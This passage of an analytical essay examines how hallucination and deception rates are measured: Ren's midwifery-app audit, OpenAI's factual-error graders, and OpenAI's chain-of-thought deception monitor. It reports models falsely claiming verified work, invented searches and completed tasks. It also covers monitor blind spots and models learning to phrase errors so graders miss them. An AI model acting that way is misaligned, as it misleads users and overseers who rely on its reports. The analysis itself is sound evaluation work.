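| "Please consult a doctor." | Refusal | No |

Calcium gluconate is the standard antidote, so the advice about it is correct, but the passage doesn't mention it. Ren's "true-hallucination rate" therefore measures how often answers are ungrounded, and some of those answers may contain nothing false.

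Lynx fails omissions and refusals even though its prompt only covers answers that add to the source or contradict it. Its training may be responsible. Half of the examples were answers that GPT-4o had subtly altered to make them wrong, so Lynx may have learned to fail bad answers in general, including evasive ones. Some refusals also contain a false statement. For example, "The guidelines don't cover this" contradicts the source if the guidelines do cover it.

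### How the rate changes between the passes

Ren publishes the number of failed answers in four of the five categories, but not the total. Adding the four gives a minimum for each arm, because the sum leaves out the "unclear" cases, which Ren describes as few. The last column of the table is Ren's separate estimate, which is meant to include the ungrounded answers Lynx missed.

| Model and prompt | Failed by Lynx, at least | Counted after second pass | Estimate with misses added |
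|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | 169 (5.7%) | 79 (2.6%) | 19.1% |
| Gemma 4, G1 (used in the app) | 132 (4.4%) | 99 (3.3%) | 23.1% |
| Gemma 4, G1+G2 | 162 (5.4%) | 106 (3.5%) | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3n, original | 248 (8.3%) | 187 (6.3%) | 27.1% |
| Gemma 3n, G1 | 326 (10.9%) | 193 (6.5%) | 45.7% |
| Gemma 3n, G1+G2 | 315 (10.5%) | 201 (6.7%) | 47.2% |
| Qwen, original | 85 (2.8%) | 75 (2.5%) | 48.2% |
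| Qwen, G1 | 119 (4.0%) | 111 (3.7%) | 83.7% |
| Qwen, G1+G2 | 33 (1.1%) | 29 (1.0%) | 96.0% |

Lynx flagged at least 169 of the answers Gemma 4 gave with its original prompt. GPT-5 classed 51 of them as contradictions, 28 as unsupported additions, 63 as omissions and 27 as refusals. Only the contradictions and unsupported additions count as fabrications, so the fabrication rate falls from 5.7% to 2.6%.

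The second pass also changes which prompt looks better. By Lynx's verdicts alone, switching Gemma 4 to G1 seems to reduce hallucination from 5.7% to 4.4%, but after the second pass the rate rises from 2.6% to 3.3%. G1 made the model less evasive, so Lynx failed fewer answers for omissions and refusals, but unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. Some of these additions are expected, since G1 lets the model name standard drugs and typical doses. If the unclear cases really are few, a developer who read only the raw fail rate would have wrongly concluded that G1 reduces hallucination.

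There is reason to doubt that, because Ren's precision figures for Lynx don't match the counts in the table. Ren gives a precision of 36% to 57% across the arms, which would make roughly half of Lynx's flags false alarms. The counts imply a much higher precision, from 47% for Gemma 4 with its original prompt to 93% for Qwen with G1. If Qwen's 111 counted answers were only 57% of the failures, Lynx must have failed about 195 answers, and 76 of those would have to be unclear. Perhaps Ren measured precision on a separate sample, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the stated range is right, Lynx's raw fail rate for the app's own arm was between 5.8% and 9.2%, not 4.4%.

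### The judge that Ren rejected

Ren first considered gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for detecting hallucinations. Ren was already using it to score other parts of the study, where it judged whether answers met criteria written by doctors. Ren had chosen it for that task after comparing five models with doctors on 6,853 examples, because its share of "met" verdicts was closest to the doctors' share.

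gpt-oss-120b then failed the validation gates for hallucination detection, which are tests that a judge must pass before its verdicts count. Ren had committed to these gates in advance. This is good practice, because a researcher who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can keep whichever judge favours the preferred model. According to Ren, gpt-oss-120b labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. In another part of the study, Gemma 4 with its original prompt avoided giving first-line advice on about a third of questions, so a judge with this fault could have made a cautious model appear to fabricate answers.

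The paper gives no further details about the gates, such as the pass marks, the number of test answers, the scores, or who decided the correct verdicts. Readers can't tell whether gpt-oss-120b failed narrowly or badly, or whether Lynx and GPT-5 passed the same gates.

Lynx has the same fault as the rejected model, but in Ren's design its judgment isn't final. GPT-5 could have judged all 26,901 answers on its own. Ren doesn't explain why it wasn't used that way, but cost is a likely reason, since screening with Lynx left only about 1,600 answers for GPT-5 to judge, plus any unclear cases.

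### What Lynx passed by mistake

GPT-5 judged only the answers that Lynx had failed, so the published rate leaves out every ungrounded answer that Lynx passed. To estimate how many there were, Ren had GPT-5 also judge 50 passed answers from each arm and applied the result to the rest.

For the app's own arm, the estimate is 23.1% instead of 3.3%, or about 690 ungrounded answers instead of 99. GPT-5 must have found fault with about 10 of the 50 sampled answers that Lynx had passed. If it was 10, the 95% interval for the share of bad answers among all those Lynx passed is wide, from about 11% to 33%. Even the low end would mean about 320 missed answers, three times as many as the audit counted. On this estimate, Lynx's recall was about 14%, although Ren describes it as catching almost everything.

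Ren publishes the estimate but advises against relying on it, because it rises with the length of the answers and so, in Ren's view, measures how much a model writes. GPT-5 compared each answer with only three passages and counted medically sound elaboration as unsupported if those passages didn't contain it. Ren's main evidence is that Qwen with G1+G2 has the lowest published rate (1.0%) and the highest estimate (96.0%).

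That is partly right. Longer answers are more likely to contain at least one unsupported claim, and many of Qwen's additions may well be true. But the audit set out to count unsupported additions, and its definition includes sound ones. The argument from Qwen also assumes that the 1.0% is correct. Lynx may miss more in long answers, since its training included datasets with many short ones, such as the name of a football team. The two columns imply a recall of 7% to 23% for the Gemma models and only 1% to 5% for Qwen. If Lynx does miss more in long answers, Qwen's low rate mostly reflects those misses, and Ren's conclusion that Gemma 4 is about as faithful as a frontier model has little support.

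The comparison between the two small models is more reliable. Gemma 3n's published rate is about twice Gemma 4's under every prompt. The estimates put Gemma 4 higher under G1+G2, at 53.9% against 47.2%, although Ren claims that they agree in every arm. This gap is well within the error of two samples of 50. A different test, using 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, gives better evidence for Gemma 4. A model grader marked 4, 11 and 15 of Gemma 3n's answers as dangerous under the three prompts, and 0, 1 and 0 of Gemma 4's. One of Gemma 3n's answers gave a penicillin dose for syphilis about ten times too low. Choosing Gemma 4 was reasonable on this evidence, even though 3.3% is a poor estimate of how often its answers go beyond their sources.

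### How much people checked

No clinician reviewed the verdicts of Lynx or GPT-5. Ren states that models produced every quality, safety and faithfulness score. Ravi and colleagues had 200 examples from Lynx's benchmark checked by people, who agreed with 94% of the labels but did not check Lynx's verdicts about midwifery.

Models also prepared the test. In *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, Ren (2026) explains that a smaller Qwen model wrote each question from a single guideline passage, and that Qwen3.5-397B, one of the three models the audit tested, graded which passages answered it. Ren compared these grades with Claude Opus 4.7's on 62 question-passage pairs, and the two models agreed on 53 at the strict standard the audit used to select passages. The grader's reasoning was also spot-checked manually, but no midwife reviewed the questions or grades at scale.

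The GPT-5 audit could confirm some of Lynx's mistakes, because Lynx may have inherited tendencies that GPT-5 shares. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote the altered answers in Lynx's training data and the explanations that trained Lynx to reason about them. Ren therefore goes too far in arguing that the audit has no shared blind spot because GPT-5 belongs to a different model family from Lynx, Gemma and the Qwen grader.

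Ren traced 16 of the counted errors to guideline passages that disagree with each other. In one case, a midwifery handbook advises a woman to repeat her emergency contraceptive pills if she vomits within three hours of taking them, while the World Health Organization's guidance gives two hours for the same kind of pills. The model received both passages, so either answer contradicts one of them. Removing the 16 cases would lower the rate in the affected arm by about half a percentage point.

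### Dangerous omissions

Ren excludes omissions and refusals because a model that leaves something out hasn't invented anything. This makes sense, because a count that combined false doses with missing ones, for example, wouldn't show whether a developer needs to stop the model from inventing doses or get it to say more.

Excluding omissions can still hide serious harm. Suppose the app tells a nurse to withhold magnesium sulfate if the woman's breathing slows or her knee reflex disappears, but leaves out the passage's condition about low urine output. The passage supports everything in the answer. But the kidneys clear magnesium, so a woman who passes little urine can build up a toxic level if the nurse follows the answer and gives the next dose. This omission could do far more damage than an unsupported but correct remark about calcium gluconate, yet only the remark would be counted.

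Wording can turn an omission into a false statement. "Withhold it only if her breathing slows or her reflex disappears" contradicts the passage, because "only" rules out the third condition. Even without "only", a nurse might reasonably read the list as complete. A grader has to decide how much an answer implies, and the paper doesn't say how GPT-5's instructions treat such cases.

A model can also lower its published rate by saying less. Gemma 4 had its lowest rate, 2.6%, with the original prompt, but under that prompt it avoided giving first-line advice on 32.7% of the Kenyan cases. G1 cut the share of cases with such avoidance to 3.2%, but someone choosing a prompt by the published rate alone would have kept the original.

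The omissions in Ren's results can't fill this gap. GPT-5 classified 26 of the app arm's failures as omissions, but these come only from answers that Lynx failed, and the other 2,963 answers may contain many more. Counting omissions properly requires a list of what each answer should include. The Kenyan cases have such lists. With G1, the answers conveyed about 28% of the key facts, up from 14% with the original prompt. That score gives every fact equal weight, so it doesn't show how many of the missing facts could have endangered a patient.

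## OpenAI's counts of factual errors in ChatGPT answers

Ren's audit compared each answer with three passages that the model had received. Many ChatGPT conversations have no such source, so OpenAI has a language model look up the facts on the web and counts the claims that are wrong. A true statement passes this check even if no document in the conversation supports it. OpenAI calls the result a hallucination rate, but it covers every kind of factual error, so the wrong year for a real battle counts as much as an invented battle.

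### The August 2025 method

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, covers two main versions of GPT-5. The fast gpt-5-main answers most questions, and gpt-5-thinking reasons at length before answering harder ones. OpenAI compared them with the models they replaced, GPT-4o and o3.

OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web while answering. A model grader, also with web access, then extracted the factual claims from each response and marked minor and major errors. OpenAI published two error rates from these verdicts, along with the number of correct claims in an average response:

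| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 models show a larger improvement in the share of responses with a major error than in the error rate per claim. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-main's error rate per claim is 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and that 44% fewer of its responses contain a major error. For gpt-5-thinking compared with o3, the reductions are 65% per claim and 78% per response.

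Part of gpt-5-main's improvement per response may come from making fewer claims. Including the wrong claims, GPT-4o made about 7.8 claims per response and gpt-5-main about 6.5. If GPT-4o had made only 6.5 claims per response, each with the same independent risk of a major error, the share of its responses with a major error would have dropped from 20.6% to about 17.5%. That drop, with no gain in accuracy, is a third of the reported improvement.

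### Two rates from the same answers

Neither of OpenAI's two rates can be worked out from the other. The 7.2 correct claims in an average gpt-5-thinking response are 95.5% of its claims, so it makes about 7.5 claims in all. By the first section's formula, which assumes that errors are independent, the share of responses with at least one error would be

1 − (1 − 0.045)^7.5 ≈ 29%

OpenAI's figure of 4.8% is six times lower, partly because it counts only major errors, while the 4.5% includes minor ones. Another reason may be that errors cluster.

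The published figures don't show how much each of these matters. In 100 responses, gpt-5-thinking makes about 34 wrong claims. These could be spread over 30 responses, only 5 of which contain a major error, or they could all be major errors in the same 5 responses. OpenAI would publish nearly the same two numbers in both cases, but 70 responses would be free of errors in the first case and 95 in the second. The figures show only that between 4.8% and 34% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained some error.

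### What 75% agreement shows

OpenAI tested the grader by having people judge the claims it had extracted. Their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI still trusts the grader because its manual review of the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is plausible, since a program with a search engine can look up every date in an answer, while a person checking hundreds of claims may skip some.

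But the inspection covered only disagreements, so it couldn't reveal errors that both the grader and the people had missed. The people also judged only claims that the grader had extracted, so they didn't check any false claims that the grader left out.

OpenAI's reason is also mainly about the grader's recall. The company does not report how often the grader marks correct claims as wrong. It also does not report how often people agreed with the grader on which errors were major, although the rate per response depends entirely on that judgment.

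The 75% agreement between the grader and people is hard to apply to the published error rates. Suppose the test had used 1,000 claims like gpt-5-thinking's, of which the grader marks 45 as wrong. The grader and people would disagree about 250 claims. The grader would have marked at most 45 of those as errors, so in at least 205 cases people would have marked an error that the grader passed. OpenAI describes something closer to the opposite. The test claims therefore probably contained many more errors than gpt-5-thinking's answers do, and agreement on them could differ a lot from agreement on ordinary answers.

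Suppose the grader catches 80% of errors and wrongly marks 3% of correct claims. Under the correction for flag rates from the first section, gpt-5-thinking's true rate is then (4.5 − 3) / (80 − 3), or 1.9%, and o3's is 12.6%. If the grader instead catches 60% of errors and never marks a correct claim, the true rates are 7.5% and 21.2%. The estimates depend heavily on the grader's accuracy, but gpt-5-thinking's rate is much lower than o3's in both cases.

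This ranking could still be wrong if the grader treats the two models differently. To create the whole gap, the grader would have to mark as false about eight more of every 100 correct claims from o3 than from gpt-5-thinking. This is possible, since the labels that Valjakka and colleagues collected show a larger difference, 16 points, for one grader on whole answers from two small models.

A second test in the same card makes it less likely. OpenAI took prompts from two public benchmarks: LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about objects and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. The grader, o3, listed the claims in each response, then checked them on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3, with or without browsing. Here o3 was grading its own answers, so any bias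 towards its own writing would have made the gap smaller. On the ChatGPT prompts, the gap was a factor of 2.8.

### Forty percent of what?

The same card reports a much higher hallucination rate for gpt-5-thinking, 40%, on SimpleQA. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes SimpleQA as a set of four thousand factual questions with short answers. The models answered from memory, without web access, so the results are weak evidence of how ChatGPT performs in ordinary use with search turned on.

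Since the model got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong, it must have left about 5% unanswered. Its 40 wrong answers per 100 questions can produce three different rates:

- Of all 100 questions, 40% got a wrong answer. This is the chance that a user who asks such a question receives a false answer.
- Of the 95 questions that the model tried to answer, it got 42% wrong. This is the risk of relying on an answer once the model has given one.
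- Of the 45 questions that it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 89%. This shows how often the model guesses when it doesn't know.

OpenAI reports the first rate, although its description of SimpleQA as measuring "accuracy for attempted answers" suggests the second. If it reported the second, accuracy and hallucination rate would add up to 100% for every model, but for gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version, they add up to 48%.

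The other results in OpenAI's card show how much the choice matters:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% | 93% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
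| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% | 35% |

By OpenAI's measure, the tiny gpt-5-thinking-nano hallucinates less than gpt-5-thinking, 31% against 40%. But it leaves 58% of the questions unanswered, and about three in four of the answers it does give are wrong. For getting answers to hard questions, gpt-5-thinking is clearly the better choice. Both small GPT-5 models do far better in the last column, which is the relevant one for someone who wants a model that leaves a question unanswered when it lacks the answer.

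OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gets almost the same number of questions right as o4-mini, the model it replaced, but gives about a third as many wrong answers because it leaves many more questions unanswered.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, calculates the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, its own test of factual knowledge, by dividing the wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't get right. By that formula, gpt-5-thinking's 40% on SimpleQA would become 89%, so a reader comparing the two companies' rates would see a large difference that comes only from the choice of denominator.

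The Omniscience rate can also make a knowledgeable model look bad. Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other 5 incorrectly. Its rate is 100%, because it guessed every time it didn't know. A second model gets 20 right and 40 wrong, and declines the other 40. It is wrong on 67% of the questions it attempts, but its Omniscience rate is only 50%. That is half the first model's rate, although the second model gives eight times as many wrong answers. Reports that give the rate should therefore also give the model's accuracy.

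### From ordinary prompts to flagged conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI's counts showed roughly how often its grader found errors in ordinary ChatGPT use. Over the following year, OpenAI moved to counting errors on prompts it chose because earlier models had trouble with them.

| Release | Prompts | Errors per claim? | Which responses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT traffic | Yes | Those with a major error |
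| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT traffic | Yes | Those with a major error |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Flagged by users | Yes | Those with any error |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Flagged by users | Yes | Those with any error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Rich in facts, flagged by users, or high-stakes | Yes | Those with any error |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Flagged by users | No | Those with any error, and those that repeat the flagged one |
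| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users | No | Those with any error, and those that repeat the flagged one |

OpenAI kept the August method for GPT-5.2. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) rates GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. OpenAI made a stronger claim in the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, which says responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives the figures behind that claim, a drop from 8.8% of responses to 6.2%, or fewer than 3 responses in 100. The models had search turned on and their reasoning set to the maximum, so people using faster settings may have seen more errors. OpenAI also warned in the announcement that the models it used to detect errors may make errors themselves.

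The December card also breaks the results down by topic. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and current news. If "hallucination rate" means what it meant in August, this is a rate per claim, and the rate per answer would be higher.

The numbers may not have been comparable over time, even while OpenAI's described method stayed the same. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Thinking made errors in 4.5% of claims and major errors in 4.8% of responses. For the December card's charts, the AI news site AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives values of 1.1% and 7.3% for the same model. If these are right, the rate per claim fell by about three quarters while the rate per response rose by about half. AIgazine's values deserve some caution, because it gives 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 where The Decoder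 gives 6.2%.

A model update is unlikely to have caused that. At 7.5 claims per response, an error rate of 1.1% gives about 8 wrong claims in 100 responses. For 7.3% of responses to contain a major error, nearly all of those wrong claims would have to be major and occur in separate responses. It seems more likely that OpenAI's grader had started to split responses into more claims, or that the prompts had changed.

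### Relative improvements in 2026

OpenAI reported percentage improvements for its March 2026 releases. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* describes two internal tests of ChatGPT's default model, one on high-stakes subjects such as medicine and law and one based on user feedback. On the high-stakes prompts, hallucinations fell by 26.8% with web access and by 19.7% without it.

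GPT-5.4 was released the same month, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no hallucination test among its baseline safety evaluations. OpenAI gave error figures in its announcement instead, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes them. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

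The gap between the two measures grew even wider with GPT-5.5. In that model's card, OpenAI reports that individual claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct", but that responses contain an error only 3% less often. It attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response than GPT-5.4. If each claim is 23% less likely to be wrong and errors are independent, about a quarter more claims per response would be enough to cancel nearly all of the benefit.

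That calculation treats the 23% as a reduction in false claims, which is probably what OpenAI meant. Taken literally, "23% more likely to be correct" would be impossible if more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct, because raising that share by 23% would put it above 100%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of prompts. One represents fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, one comes from conversations that users flagged, and one consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. For each set, OpenAI reports errors per claim and how many responses contain any error. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a collection of sourced claims, records OpenAI's figures for two of the sets. Compared with GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on the high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions and 37.3% fewer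 inaccurate claims on the flagged conversations.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports how often a response contains any error and how often the model repeats an error that a user had flagged. It no longer reports the error rate per claim. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures. OpenAI found that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that give the model little time to reason. OpenAI expects the error rates on these prompts to be much higher than in ordinary use, and warns against treating them as rates for ordinary use.

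### Testing on past failures

OpenAI has a good reason to prefer hard prompts, because they produce more errors and so make it possible to detect a difference between models with fewer responses. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI describes its tests as a sensitive research signal. Suppose a new model makes a fifth fewer errors than the old one. If the error rate falls from 5% of responses to 4%, about 6,700 responses from each model are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If hard prompts raise the rates to 50% and 40%, fewer than 400 from each model are enough.

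But choosing prompts because an earlier model failed on them puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose an old model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and OpenAI uses those 100 as a test. The old model gets only 70 wrong on a second attempt, because some of its original errors were due to chance. A new model gets 50 wrong, so it seems to make 29% fewer errors. But on the other 900 questions, the old model might get 30 wrong on a second attempt and the new model 50. Both models would then make 100 errors in 1,000 answers, so the new model would be no more accurate overall.

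How much this affects Astra's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol depends on which models' users supplied the flags, and OpenAI says only "our prior models". The comparison is fairly even if most of the flags came from users of models older than Sol, but if many came from users of Sol itself, some of Astra's advantage is probably a selection effect. The second measure is more susceptible to this effect, because an error that Sol once made is more likely to be typical of Sol than of Astra.

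Users are also more likely to flag errors they can recognise. A user will probably notice if ChatGPT gets the name of her employer wrong, but she may believe an invented study in an unfamiliar field and so not report it. Users may also flag correct statements by mistake, and a new model that repeats one might count as reproducing an error unless OpenAI checks the flags first. The card doesn't mention such a check.

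The change of prompts makes several tempting comparisons invalid:

- Astra's error rate against the 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. The prompts are different, and Astra's rate includes minor errors.
- Astra's error rate against the share of bad answers that ChatGPT users get. OpenAI warns against this one itself.
- Improvements multiplied across releases. If claims were 33% less likely to be false in GPT-5.4 and 23% less likely again in GPT-5.5, the combined reduction looks like 48%. That holds only if OpenAI used the same prompts and the same grader for both, and the chain ends at GPT-5.6 anyway because there is no rate per claim.

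Two models in the same card can still be compared on the prompts used there, apart from the selection problem. OpenAI could restore comparisons across cards by keeping one fixed sample of ordinary prompts and running each new model on it with the same grader. As part of its work on deception, it still estimates how often some other behaviours, including fabricating facts, occur in representative traffic.

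### Anthropic's categories

Anthropic tests separately for factual hallucinations and input hallucinations, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Judging by the name, input hallucinations concern material that the user supplies, or fails to supply, rather than facts about the world. OpenAI's counts of factual errors have no such category, though OpenAI does test for answers about missing images, which it classes as deception.

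Anthropic also treats hallucination as a question of honesty. According to the summary, its definition includes expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. By that standard, declining to answer is good behavior, and guessing may not be, even if the guess is right. OpenAI's counts on ChatGPT conversations measure only whether the claims are right, so a lucky guess is not counted as an error.

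According to the summary, Claude Mythos Preview did better than every earlier Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. That result compares Claude models only with one another, and OpenAI's tests compare only OpenAI's models, on conversations from its own users. Neither can show whether Claude makes fewer factual errors than ChatGPT. A fair comparison would need to give both companies' models the same questions, use the same grader, and calculate error rates with the same denominator.

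### Release, blocking and training

None of these hallucination tests has an error rate at which OpenAI would delay a model, and the GPT-5.5 Instant card describes its tests as a research signal. Other tests can delay a model. For example, Astra had to go through what OpenAI calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process", which concerned misaligned behaviour, before OpenAI staff could use it internally.

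As OpenAI describes it, the factual grader also checks responses in tests and doesn't withhold answers from users. In its overview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI does describe classifiers that can stop unsafe answers during generation and scans that block unsafe outputs in real time, but it doesn't mention factual errors as a reason for either.

Training is the most likely use of these counts. OpenAI says that reducing factual hallucinations was one of its focuses in training GPT-5, both when the model browses and when it relies on memory. The Mythos Preview summary likewise calls hallucination reduction a core training objective at Anthropic. Neither statement shows that the published counts were used in training. OpenAI does say in the GPT-5 card that it scored responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and used the score as a reward in training. It does not say this about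 the factual grader.

The distinction affects how much to trust the 4.5% figure. Training on a grader's verdicts teaches a model to avoid the errors the grader catches, and possibly to phrase other errors in ways the grader misses. The grader's count would then fall faster than the true number of errors. If OpenAI did train on its grader's verdicts, it would need a different grader, or people, to measure the result.

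## False reports of completed work: OpenAI's deception monitor

The grader that OpenAI uses to count factual errors looks up claims on the web, so it can't check a statement such as "I ran the tests and they all pass". Checking that statement requires the record of what the model did, as with the library assistant's false report of a renewal.

Invented actions are in one respect easier to check than invented facts, because a complete log with no test run proves that a model's claim to have run a test is false. If the log does contain a run, someone still has to check whether the result matches what the model reported.

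In an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.6 Sol described an equation in an internal research draft as computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. When challenged, it found that the script had assigned the known target value and that the integral it had cited never produced the result. A fact-checker who looked up the value might have found nothing wrong.

The same is true of "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator and told users that it had searched the web, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. The calculation could be correct even though the search never happened.

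OpenAI counts false reports of completed work as deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The definition also covers a model that confidently states an answer it is unsure of, even if the answer turns out to be right. OpenAI thinks models can learn this behaviour in training. If a grader can't tell a finished task from a convincing claim to have finished it, both earn the same reward.

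### The monitor in the GPT-5 card

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI ran a monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor read the chain of thought, the reasoning that o3 and gpt-5-thinking write before they answer, and flagged signs of deception. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking.

A second step sorted the flags into categories. OpenAI had already seen o3 make false claims about its actions, report tasks as complete when they weren't and invent past experiences. The monitor flagged gpt-5-thinking less often than o3 in every category except one, deciding not to cite sources despite instructions to cite them.

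OpenAI adds that in many of these cases there was no relevant source to cite. The model broke an instruction, but following it would have meant inventing a citation, which is worse. A response without a citation doesn't necessarily contain a fabricated statement, so 2.1% isn't a fabrication rate even if every flag is correct. The total also mixes minor kinds of deception with more serious ones.

### Whether the error rates carry over

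OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, and estimated its precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. These figures may not hold outside that set. The monitor flags 21 of every 1,000 gpt-5-thinking responses. If 81% of the flags are right, about 17 of the flagged responses are deceptive, and if those are 84% of all deceptive responses, there are about 20 in total. The true rate would then be 2.0%, almost the same as the flag rate of 2.1%.

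But precision depends on how common deception is, and the card doesn't give the share of deceptive conversations in the internal set. If half of 1,000 conversations were deceptive, the monitor would catch 420 of those 500. With a precision of 81%, it would flag about 519 conversations in total, so about 99 would be false alarms. That is a false-positive rate of nearly 20% among the 500 non-deceptive conversations.

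With that false-positive rate, the monitor would flag nearly 20% of ordinary responses even if none were deceptive, but it flagged only 2.1%. Either far less than half of the internal set was deceptive, or the monitor has a much lower false-positive rate on ordinary conversations than on that set. The second explanation is quite plausible, because people who build test sets often include borderline cases, while most ordinary conversations contain little that looks deceptive.

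The same reasoning works for any share. If d is the deceptive share of the internal set, then

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × d / (1 − d)

The table shows estimates of how often each model was deceptive, calculated with this formula and then the standard correction for flag rates. "Impossible" means that the monitor would have flagged more responses than it did.

| Deceptive share of the internal set (assumed) | False-positive rate | True rate, gpt-5-thinking | True rate, o3 |
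|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 2.2% | Impossible | 3.2% |
| 50% | 19.7% | Impossible | Impossible |

The measured error rates can therefore apply to gpt-5-thinking's ordinary responses only if less than about 10% of the internal set was deceptive. Even then, the 81% precision wouldn't hold for both models. If 5% of the set was deceptive, about 79% of the flags on o3's responses would be correct but only 51% of those on gpt-5-thinking's, because fewer of its responses would be deceptive.

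If only the recall of 84% carries over, gpt-5-thinking's true rate could be anywhere from zero (if every flag is false) to 2.5% (if every flag is correct). The gap between the two models' true rates is easier to estimate. If the monitor has the same recall and false-positive rate on both models, the gap is 2.7 points divided by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate can't be above 2.1%, so the gap is between 3.2 and 3.3 points, and o3's true rate is between 3.3% and 5.7%.

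The monitor's results are decent evidence that gpt-5-thinking deceives less often than o3, but only if the monitor catches the same share of each model's deceptive responses. If it caught 84% of o3's and only 37% of gpt-5-thinking's, and raised no false alarms, both models would have a true deception rate of 5.7%. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can detect only deception that shows up there, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than its predecessor's.

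The units may not match either, since OpenAI reports flags per response but describes the internal set as made up of conversations.

### Tests that provoke false reports

OpenAI also tested both models in situations where false reports were likely, and measured the share of responses that a classifier called deceptive:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
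| Browsing tasks with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about an image, with the image removed | 87% | 9% |

The coding test used 11 types of obstacle, and gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of them. The problem is clearest in the image test, where o3 responded deceptively almost nine times in ten when asked about a missing image.

These improvements are large, but OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on the same kinds of situations. It gave the model coding tasks that it couldn't complete, such as ones that were too big or needed network access it didn't have. It also disabled tools or made them return error codes, and removed important content from users' requests. In each case, OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The three tests therefore mainly show that the model learned the behavior it was trained on.

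A fourth test, AbstentionBench, is an outside benchmark that is less similar to that training. Its questions are badly posed, lack necessary details or have no answer. The correct response is to decline, which o3 did 44% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 53%. Failures to decline fell by about 16%, compared with 64% to 90% in the other three tests. AbstentionBench measures something slightly different, since a model can fail to decline without claiming to have done anything. Still, the result suggests that the honesty training carries over only partly to unfamiliar cases.

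None of these rates estimates ordinary use. For a given obstacle, such as a broken search tool, the rate in ordinary use is roughly

share of tasks that meet the obstacle × share of those that end in a false report

The tests measure how often the model makes a false report after search fails, but not how often search fails. If search fails in 1 of every 200 tasks that need it (an invented figure), a 61% rate of false reports after a failure means about 3 false reports per 1,000 such tasks. A company whose search tool fails ten times as often would see about 30 per 1,000 with the same model.

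### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

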